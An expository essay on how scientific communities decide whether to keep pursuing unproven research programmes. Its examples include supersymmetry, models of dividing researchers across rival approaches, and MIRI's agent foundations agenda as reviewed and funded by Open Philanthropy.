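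Supersymmetry, which physicists developed in the early 1970s, is a proposed symmetry that gives every known type of particle a partner with a different spin. Many physicists came to expect the partners to have masses of up to around a trillion electronvolts, within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. This version, low-energy supersymmetry, would explain why the Higgs boson is so light, because quantum effects that ought to make it far heavier would largely cancel between particles and their partners. The lightest partner might also make up the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies.

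The collider has found no partners. In the models most often used to interpret its data, the partner of the gluon, the particle that binds quarks together, would now have to be heavier than about two trillion electronvolts. Supersymmetry could still be true, because its hard core does not fix the partners' masses and supporters can always raise them. But heavier partners cancel the unwanted effects less well, so raising the masses makes the explanation of the Higgs boson's mass worse. The searches have therefore weakened one of the main reasons for expecting the partners at energies that people can reach. By Lakatos's test, this version of the programme has been degenerating empirically, because physicists have confirmed none of its novel predictions, although they could say where to look for the partners.

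Someone comparing supersymmetry and neural networks in 1985 would probably have chosen wrongly, because supersymmetry had elegant mathematics and many talented supporters, while neural networks had a reputation for having failed. How easily each could be tested is a more useful difference than the length of the wait, since both have been through decades of disappointment. People could build and test better neural networks at modest cost, and sometimes did, while physicists who wanted to test low-energy supersymmetry often had to wait for a new accelerator.

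People who argue for persistence cite the stories of neural networks, Copernicus and Prout, but such stories are a biased sample. Suppose that a thousand programmes go thirty years without success and that ten of them then recover. If historians write about all ten recoveries and only five of the failures, two-thirds of the programmes a reader has heard of will have recovered, although the true figure is 1%. Failures are easy to overlook even within a famous success. Planck spent years trying to fit the quantum into classical physics, and some of his colleagues thought this close to a tragedy, but few people cite it when they recommend patience.

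Some programmes would have succeeded if their members had not given up, but nobody can write their histories. We therefore can't learn from the histories we have how often people persist for too long or stop too soon. To find out, somebody would have to list programmes when they begin and follow all of them.

### Writing a stopping rule

Feyerabend's question, why not wait a little longer, does have an answer if supporters will say how soon they expect a success. Suppose that a programme has an even chance of being sound, and that a sound programme has a 10% chance each year of producing its first clear success. If none has come after n years, the chance that the programme is sound is

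P(sound | n years without success) = 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.9ⁿ + 1)

This chance falls to about 26% after ten years, 11% after twenty and 4% after thirty. If the work is worth continuing only while the chance is above 10%, the programme's members should stop after about 21 years. Stopping a year earlier or later would make little difference, but it would not be reasonable to wait for ever, because each year without success is a little more evidence against the programme.

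How long it is reasonable to persist depends heavily on the expected rate of success. If a sound programme has only a 2% chance of success each year, thirty years of failure leave its chance of being sound at about 35%, and that chance would take about 109 years to fall to 10%. A supporter who gives the lower figure is asking for much more patience and admitting that success is unlikely during any one person's career, which should make the programme less attractive to join. If she starts with the higher figure and switches to the lower one after twenty bad years, she is adjusting her timetable as Bohr's supporters adjusted his formula.

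A workable rule has to set the expected pace before the work starts and define success. A confirmed prediction would count, as would solving a problem that people outside the programme already cared about, but new recruits and restatements of the central idea would not. The rule also has to specify which setbacks will extend the deadline. If testing a prediction requires a collider that opens five years late, an extension is fair. If supporters think of an explanation only after a failed test, they should also offer a new prediction with its own deadline. Someone outside the programme should decide whether it has met the standard, because its members have the most to lose by admitting that it hasn't.

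Finally, the rule must state what people will do if the deadline passes without success. In 2000 a group of physicists in Copenhagen bet on whether anyone would detect a supersymmetric particle by a set date. They later extended the bet, and in 2016 those who had bet on supersymmetry conceded. They had agreed in advance on what to look for and when to stop waiting, but the only penalty was a bottle of cognac, and the bet did not require anyone to change what they worked on.

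## Spreading researchers across rival programmes

The advice to put most, but not all, of a community's resources into the programme that has been progressing doesn't specify the share. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) offered a way to calculate it.

Kitcher begins with an imaginary version of the eighteenth-century dispute between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Until noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. Then Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides as soon as they hear the news. A ruler who wanted the community to reach the truth would prefer some chemists to be less clear-headed, because both theories deserve work when the evidence is so close. Kitcher thinks chemistry lost nothing when Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than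 was reasonable. He also thinks geology benefited because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large.

Kitcher doubts that the distinction between belief and pursuit solves the problem by itself. He argues that someone working alone who wants true beliefs should also pursue the theory that is more likely to be true, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. He overlooks Peirce's point that an unlikely idea can be worth testing first if the test is quick. But he is right that a researcher has an extra reason to work on the less likely theory if enough of her colleagues are already working on the other one.

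### How to divide four researchers

Suppose that programme A is the right one with probability 0.6 and programme B with probability 0.4. If n researchers work on the right programme, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and nobody can succeed on the wrong one. A community of four has these choices:

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56% |
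| 3 | 1 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 65% |
| 0 | 4 | 37.5% |

Even if all four researchers agree that A is more likely to be right, they will do best by splitting evenly between A and B. The first person on B adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, while a fourth person on A would add less than 4, because three people are already likely to succeed if A is right.

Kitcher gives a general condition for this kind of case. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two methods would succeed with unlimited labour, N the number of researchers, and k a measure of how quickly the methods respond to work. If n researchers give the first method a chance p₁(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), and similarly for the second, the community should divide when

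ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

In the example the left side is about 0.4 and the right side about 2.8, so the condition is easily met.

The result depends on the first few researchers achieving the most. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. In one example, a programme needs ten people to realise its full chance of success, five people give it half that chance, and one gives it less than 3%. If A and B both follow this pattern, a community of ten should put everyone on A, and a lone dissenter on B would slightly reduce the chance of success. A community of twenty should put ten on each. So a small field may have good reason to concentrate on one programme, even if a larger field with the same opinions should divide.

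Kitcher's calculation for methods assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. For rival theories, he assumes that only a true theory can overcome all its known problems, an assumption he calls "very optimistic". Sommerfeld's success with Bohr's atom is a reason not to rely on this assumption.

### Credit for being first

Scientists may spread out across rival theories without being assigned to them, because they disagree. Kuhn thought that scientists share values such as simplicity and accuracy but interpret and weigh them differently, and that the resulting disagreement spreads the community's risk. Lichtenstein adds that rival programmes often concentrate on different questions, so researchers can divide between them by choosing the problems they find important. But nothing in this process ensures that each programme gets the right number of researchers.

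Ambitious researchers might divide themselves better. Kitcher imagines researchers who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a programme succeeds, each person working on it has an equal chance of the prize, so a crowded programme is less attractive. In the example above, each of four people on A would have a 14% chance of winning, so one moves to B, where the chance is 20%. A second person would have only a 15% chance on B, compared with 17.5% on A, so the others stay. Without anyone trying to help the community, its members end up divided three to one, with a 72.5% chance of success, close to the best possible 75%.

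Ambition is less effective at spreading researchers across programmes when a programme needs a critical mass. Suppose all twenty members of the larger community work on A. Each has a 3% chance of winning the prize, and anyone who moved to B alone would have about a 1% chance. At least four would have to move together for each of them to have a better chance than before. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them may therefore make a community more flexible.

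Science rewards discoveries by the *priority rule*, which gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and little or nothing to anyone else. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule helps to distribute effort efficiently when a second success would add little to the first. In his model, as Rubin and Schneider summarise it in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it. More of them join the programmes that look more promising, but some join others.

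Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several possible causes of *herding*, in which one programme ends up with far more researchers than it should have. Competition for credit may also damage the work itself. In Hill and Stein's model, from *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush for fear that somebody else will publish first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages people from repeating earlier experiments, so a community may credit and build on a false finding.

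Credit also doesn't always go to the person who made a discovery first. Rubin and Schneider argue that scientists usually credit whoever they first hear about. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Few people noticed, and John Bell received the credit after finding the flaw independently in the 1960s. In Rubin and Schneider's model, crediting people this way can put less well-connected groups at a disadvantage and move the division of labour away from the best one.

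The priority rule, which rewards the first correct answer, probably helps young programmes least. It encourages a researcher to try an unpopular approach only if she expects others to recognise a correct answer. When they can't, credit may go to work that attracts attention, which gives newcomers who want credit a reason to join the group everyone already talks about.

### Slow exchange of results

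A community may also stay divided because its members are slow to learn of each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's main example is the history of stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. His study convinced most researchers, who concentrated on stomach acid for the next two decades. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that a bacterium was the main cause, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. If fewer people had read Palmer's study, some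 might have kept looking for bacteria.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains Zollman's model with a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know this. In each round, every doctor gives a thousand patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her opinion by Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. In one version, every doctor sees everyone's results. In another, the doctors form a ring, and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours'.

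Zollman found that the ring settled on the better drug more often than the group in which everyone shared results, although it took longer. When everyone shares results, an unlucky run of results with the new drug can persuade all the doctors to drop it. They then collect no more data on it and never discover their mistake. In the ring, the bad results spread slowly, so someone is likely to be still using the new drug when better results come in.

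Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other parameter values. With six doctors, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and practically vanished at 53%. It also shrank in larger groups. With a hundred doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better drug, and the fully connected group found it 99.1% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Sharing results slowly helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the two options were hard to tell apart.

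Rosenstock and colleagues reject the inference that a young research field should share less because it often has few people and ambiguous data. Their parameters don't correspond neatly to anything measurable in a real field, and nobody knows at the start how different two options will turn out to be. They add that researchers who are short of data need their colleagues' results. They would rather have some people deliberately try the option that looks worse, as Kitcher's ruler would have them do.

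The more general idea has held up better. Zollman called it *transient diversity*, meaning that a community should explore several options for long enough to avoid dropping a good one too soon, and then agree. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this helped across different versions of the model. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that some ways of producing diversity can prevent the agreement that should follow. Zollman found this himself when he gave the researchers in his model very strong initial opinions. When they shared all their results, they explored both options and usually settled on the better one, but when they saw only their neighbours' results, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

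### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher and Zollman give researchers two options, but a new field may have hundreds of possible approaches, most of them untried. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a landscape. Each patch is one approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The patch's height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. Simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and can learn a patch's height only by going there or by observing others.

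The simplest scientists in the model ignore everyone else. They move forward one patch and continue if it is higher than the last. If it is lower, they go back and turn in a random direction. If it is level, they usually stay put, with a 2% chance of moving in a new direction. Weisberg and Muldoon compared these loners with *followers*, who prefer approaches that others have already tried, and *mavericks*, who avoid them. Groups of followers did worse than the loners, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore suggest that a mixture of the two may be ideal in many fields, particularly if being a maverick is riskier or more expensive.

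In 2015 Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that programming errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to see a benefit from dividing labour that their model had not demonstrated. They also showed that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy, and that learning from others may help little on more rugged landscapes. Johanna Thoma objected that same year that the model made implausible assumptions about how scientists move. In her own version, a mixture of explorers and followers did have an advantage, as long as they were not too inflexible or too ignorant of one another's work.

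A later model, in *Better than best*, varies how people copy instead of whether they do. Groups whose members copied a random solution from among those better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Choosing at random preserves some of the variety that is quickly lost when everyone copies the leader.

These results depend on the shape of the landscape and the rules of movement, so drawing advice from any one result is risky. Unlike members of a pre-paradigmatic field, the simulated scientists in Weisberg and Muldoon's model also know how significant their patch is as soon as they reach it, and they all judge significance in nearly the same way.

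### Arguing for a theory one doesn't believe

Someone who works on the less likely theory usually also has to answer objections to it, persuade journals to publish her work and keep going when most of her colleagues disagree. In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), the philosopher Will Fleisher calls the appropriate attitude *endorsement*. A researcher who endorses a theory is committed to developing it and arguing for it while inquiry continues, but she doesn't have to believe it. Her reasons can include evidence that the theory is true and also the good of the research community. For example, she may endorse it because too few people are working on it.

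Endorsement would help keep the split in the example of four researchers. If the two researchers on B gave up at the first good objection, the community would soon be back to four on A. Committed advocates are also more likely to find the best reply to an objection, if there is one. But advocacy goes further than pursuit, because other people may take what an advocate says as evidence.

Colleagues who know the field can allow for this, as a judge allows for a barrister being paid to argue one side. Newcomers and funders often can't. Suppose two people are working on each programme and four more researchers join the community. If two join each side, the chance of success rises from 75% to about 94%. If B's advocates persuade all four to join B, it rises only to about 84%. The advocates endorsed B because doing so would improve the distribution of researchers, so they lose that reason if their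 advocacy makes the distribution worse. The danger is greater for a programme without results, because its supporters' confidence is one of the few things outsiders can observe.

An advocate can avoid much of the harm by being open about what she believes. She can make the best case for B in her papers and still tell a prospective student that she thinks B is probably wrong, and why she works on it anyway. Fleisher's account doesn't require her to hide this, but she may have a strong incentive to do so if she competes for money with people who sound more certain. Outsiders also need to see the results that an advocate would rather not mention. Rosenstock and colleagues report a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some researchers try only to win others over, whatever the evidence. In that model, well-connected communities did better than sparsely connected ones.

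### The portfolio argument in AI safety

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to her own field in August 2017. She recommended a portfolio approach, in which a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about how advanced AI might turn out. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations. She acknowledged that MIRI's research was somewhat controversial, but thought it quite useful to the field as a whole because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

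Krakovna's argument allows people to support an agenda without settling whether its assumptions are true. A funder who thinks MIRI is probably wrong can still want somebody to work on its agenda in case it is right. However, "reasonable" has to exclude assumptions too unlikely to deserve anyone's time, and the argument gives no threshold for this.

The probability of being right at which B deserves a researcher depends on how many researchers there are and what else they could work on. In a community of four with the returns described earlier, B deserves one researcher only if that probability is above about 11%. In a community of ten, 0.2% is enough, because the tenth person on A would add almost nothing. The argument seems to favour unlikely ideas so strongly only because the example has just one of them.

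Suppose instead that A has a 50% chance of being right and fifty other programmes have a 1% chance each. The best plan for ten researchers is to put six on A and one on each of four others, which raises the community's chance of success only from about 50% to 51%. The remaining forty-six programmes get nobody, though supporters of each could truthfully say that it covers an assumption nobody else is exploring. If the less likely programmes also need a critical mass of researchers, one person working alone on each may achieve little or nothing, and those four people would do more good elsewhere.

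A supporter of a neglected agenda therefore has to explain why researchers should join it rather than another neglected agenda. This requires at least a rough estimate of its chances and of what a small group could achieve. Her case also weakens as researchers join. In the example, the second researcher on a long shot adds only half as much as the first, so an agenda that deserved one more person in 2017 may not deserve another now.

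## The case for agent foundations and how others judged it

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and helped organise conferences. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Very few people then worked on alignment, and nobody had an AI system general enough to experiment on. MIRI chose to start with mathematical theory. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, decided several times whether to fund this work and published its reasons.

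### What MIRI proposed to study

MIRI called the core of its agenda *highly reliable agent design*, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Theorists had already described an ideal agent, called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the best expected reward. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power. Its definition also places it outside the world it acts on, so it cannot treat itself as a physical thing that others might copy, predict or damage.

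MIRI wanted to know what good reasoning would be for an agent without these privileges. It asked how such an agent should decide when others can predict its decision, when it could trust a successor more powerful than itself, and how it should reason when it cannot work out everything that follows from its own beliefs.

MIRI justified the work by arguing that people without a satisfactory account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing such a system. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought that some mistakes that look small early on could make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

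In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) describes how MIRI picked its problems. Its researchers imagined designing an aligned system with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even then. This positive heuristic resembles Newton's, which also began with models too simple to be true. But Newton could eventually compare his models with the observed planets, while MIRI's plan had no obvious point at which data would arrive before somebody built a very capable AI.

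### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

One of these obstacles is that the usual theory of probability assumes *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every consequence of what one already knows. As a reviewer explains in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the theory gives a probability of either 0 or 1 that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7, because the digit follows from the definition of π. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would say about 1/10, which the theory doesn't allow. An AI system faces the same problem when it has to guess what a long computation will produce, perhaps one like its own reasoning.

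A solution has to give different statements probabilities that are consistent with one another. The probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to 1, and a statement should be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A set of probabilities that obeys all such rules is called *coherent*, and no computer program can calculate one for all the statements of ordinary arithmetic. MIRI's researchers therefore looked for programs that give provisional probabilities after each stage of computation and approach a coherent set as the computation continues.

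They published two partial answers in 2016, each a program for assigning probabilities to statements. One respected logical relations, so it never gave statements known to be mutually exclusive probabilities that added up to more than 1. The other learned from observed patterns. Given enough digits of π, it would assign the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to its being 3. According to Soares, neither result was compelling alone, and the simple methods behind them seemed incompatible.

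Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues combined the two in *Logical Induction*, which MIRI released that September. They treat probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A *logical inductor* is a process that sets the prices each day so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

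Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for digits of π that nobody has yet calculated. A trader who sells one share in each of a thousand such statements receives $300 and later pays out about $100. She can repeat this forever, so a logical inductor's prices must move towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a better pattern in the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor. They also showed that this one condition implies many properties people had wanted separately. A logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, reflect patterns long before proofs are available, and become accurate even for statements about its own current prices. This was a success by the standard of solving a problem that people outside the programme already cared about, since philosophers had long wanted an account of uncertainty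 about mathematics. But the program is far too slow to use, and the theorems mostly guarantee good behaviour eventually, with no bound on how long it takes.

### Four reasons to do the work

A theorem about ideal reasoning helps with alignment only if something connects it to a safe machine. MIRI's supporters described several connections, often without separating them. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments, called incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

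The incidental utility argument, the most modest, is that the research improves our understanding of some matters relevant to safety, whether or not other research would do more. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people foresee failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. The argument depends on little except alignment being a real problem, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer this agenda to another. The research might also do harm, since a better theory of reasoning could help people build powerful AI before they can align it. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

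According to the other three arguments, alignment is hopeless without this kind of research. MIRI used the word *deconfusion* for becoming able to think about a subject without constantly getting confused, as people eventually did with infinity and electromagnetism. Yudkowsky compared aligning an AI without such understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The argument assumes that people can reduce their confusion about agency by working on it directly, and that less confused people will then find ways to make AI safe, but it doesn't require a finished theory.

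Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this leaves too many steps between the research and a safe system. An inexact theory may be useful in its original setting, but each theory or design that people build on it adds an assumption that may fail. Ngo pointed out that research on machine learning safety also reduces confusion. Deconfusion is also hard for outsiders to measure. Logical induction is the best evidence that it can happen, since it turned a vague question about good reasoning into a definition and a proof. Most claims to be less confused don't come with such definite results.

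Precise specification is a more demanding version of deconfusion. The aim is a theory of rationality exact enough that people could build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher quoted by Rice and Manheim, expected this to be possible at some point. The argument assumes that such a theory exists, that people can find it in time and that it would work in a practical system. Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be exact enough. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the details of good reasoning were probably messy.

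The prediction argument asks for still more. The theory would have to let people take any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands, and predict roughly what it will do. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes this true of at least one advanced system, and prediction requires a theory that makes it true of all of them:

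precise specification: ∃x P(x)

prediction: ∀x P(x)

Critics sometimes attributed the prediction argument to MIRI, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made it. Wentworth does defend it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics, but in practice it lets physicists predict things they could never calculate particle by particle. The objections to precise specification apply here too, and this goal is harder to reach because the theory would fail if it left out even one important kind of system.

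The same evidence can weaken one of these arguments and barely affect another. The success of neural networks, which people build without a theory of how they reason, weakens the hope that developers would wait for a precise specification. It makes a theory that could predict such networks more valuable, though no easier to find. It hardly affects the argument from incidental utility. Supporters who move from one argument to another can therefore defend the agenda against almost any result, and Rice and Manheim note that supporters have often been ambiguous about which argument they were making.

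### The review of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff found the work unusually hard to judge because it belonged to no established academic field. They asked MIRI for its best results of the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff to show what an additional researcher might contribute. MIRI sent five results, all in highly reliable agent design, and four of them concerned uncertainty about mathematics or computation.

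Seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged the novelty, difficulty and significance of the written papers. One question was whether a student in the reviewer's department could make comparable progress in a month, or whether only a few people in the field could do so in six months. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also considered how much such work would reduce the risks of AI. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result.

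The reviewers liked one paper much better than the rest. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software in which a formal system of logic can reason about a version of itself, a step towards programs that check their own updates before installing them. The external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. Two advisers also thought it was a real advance, but both doubted that advanced AI would reason by proving theorems. One adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen, and the other rated it less promising than usual.

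The paper on respecting logical relations was received less warmly. An external reviewer objected that its guarantees apply only after unlimited time, so someone who must decide soon has no assurance that the current probability is any good. An adviser added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing. This adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go. But the adviser also noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning, and could imagine that effort becoming more exciting. The adviser judged its promise well, since logical induction later solved that problem.

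Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

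Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, thought this comparison unfair. He thought much of the value lay in stating the problems mathematically, and that some might not be hard to solve after that. Yudkowsky had gone further in an email before the reviews, which Soares reprints. He wrote that a difficult proof usually shows where MIRI is still "flailing around", and that techniques fit for a safe AI will probably have very simple cores. The reviewers had to say how hard each result was to obtain, so they were measuring something that Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, did not regard as progress. Such disagreement is to be expected in a pre-paradigmatic field. But if Yudkowsky was right, MIRI still needed another way to tell which simple ideas were important.

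MIRI had also predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If bad reviews are equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' theorem they are not evidence either way. The prediction may have been a fair warning about the reviewers' limited time, but it also meant that MIRI offered outsiders no quick way to find out if its work was poor.

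Soares's detailed forecasts were easier to check. He gave the paper on learning from patterns only an 8% chance of a "good" rating from external reviewers, and they were critical of it. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10%, but it turned out to be the reviewers' favourite. He said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one wrote that the pattern-learning paper's results were not established because of problems in a proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

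Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, although it thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Its reasons went beyond the research it had reviewed. MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in detail, it brought new people into the field, and its approach was unlike anyone else's. Its researchers had also thought about the subject for longer than most of the people judging them, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, was the most optimistic about their work. Open Philanthropy added that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. This was a loose stopping rule, since Open Philanthropy would itself decide what counted as a stronger case.

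### Dewey's doubts and the larger grant

Dewey published his own reasons in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that people should worry about building an advanced AI they could not explain, but he doubted that this agenda would supply the explanation.

His main reason was that he could find no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI, the obvious candidate, had inspired them, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. If advanced AI resembled the neural networks of the day, MIRI's concepts might not apply to it. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. Even some who took the dangers seriously and liked other parts of MIRI's research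 did not support it.

Dewey was careful about this second kind of evidence. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory but that few philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication and MIRI's distance from universities. He didn't excuse the rest of the agenda in the same way, because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory spoke well of it, while most of the advisers who had studied the other work did not.

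He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the agenda would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. But he expected them to do other work, and he preferred an approach based largely on Christiano's ideas, training an AI system to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve. He thought MIRI's agenda would have little to add if that approach succeeded, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%.

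Soares answered that basic theory had helped in similar fields before, citing Shannon on information, Turing on computation and Bayes on probability. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. Another reader suggested that Christiano's approach might look better only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. Agendas of different ages are hard to compare because researchers have had more time both to get results from the older one and to find its faults.

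Events since then have favoured Dewey on whether the work would apply to real systems. Companies now train their AI models partly on human demonstrations and on human ratings of the models' answers, and MIRI's theories have had little part in building them. People have therefore built powerful AI without the understanding MIRI considered necessary, though MIRI may still be right that these training methods will fail to make much more capable systems safe.

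Dewey did not want to end the research. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether the agenda was more important than it looked. He also said that an example of the theory helping with an actual AI system would change his mind. His recommendation is therefore close to a staged bet, with a small first stage and a sign to watch for.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the main change was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now had a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial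 chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several other large grants in the field.

One enthusiast among the many people a funder has consulted is limited evidence, much like one successful forecaster in a large crowd. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on this basis alone. The review made MIRI's technical quality easier for it to judge, but nobody had yet supplied the example Dewey wanted. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the funder might give more, provided it did not supply over half of MIRI's income. Open Philanthropy made further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

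### Ngo's request for advance predictions

The argument about evidence resumed in 2021, in conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky that MIRI published. Yudkowsky held that an AI system able to solve very hard problems would be good at pursuing goals in general, and would therefore be dangerous by default. He relied partly on *expected utility theory*, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The theory's supporters argue that an agent who doesn't choose this way wastes resources. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with, but less money. Yudkowsky thought this idea was fundamental enough to support conclusions about minds very different from ours.

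Ngo asked what the theory had predicted in advance. He thought that a deep theory should have many applications its inventors had not considered. Yudkowsky replied that many people could not recognise a simple structure that extends to new cases because they had never found one. He also treated the question partly as a demand for modesty. Some readers thought this missed the point, because Ngo was asking how anyone else could check that Yudkowsky could reliably recognise a powerful theory.

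In the discussion that followed, Wentworth, who shared Yudkowsky's view of such theories, made a prediction about bacteria. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B by one chemical route, and B back into A by another. Wentworth predicted that if the round trip uses energy, the cell will suppress one of the routes. He extended this to any number of reactions. At any time, an observer should be able to assign every substance in the cell's metabolism a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products.

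To see how the general rule covers the simple case, suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, E, and turning B back into A uses none. The cell should run both reactions only if

value(B) ≥ value(A) + value(E)

value(A) ≥ value(B)

Together these imply that value(E) is zero or less. But energy has positive value to a cell, so the cell should not run both reactions at once. The same argument applies to a loop of any length.

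Wentworth said he had seen no experimental results on the question, but the simple case was already known. Biochemists call such loops futile cycles, and textbooks explain how cells usually switch off one direction while the other is running. Only the claim about whole networks of reactions could have surprised a biologist. Wentworth allowed for exceptions, particularly in signalling networks, where a cell may use energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly.

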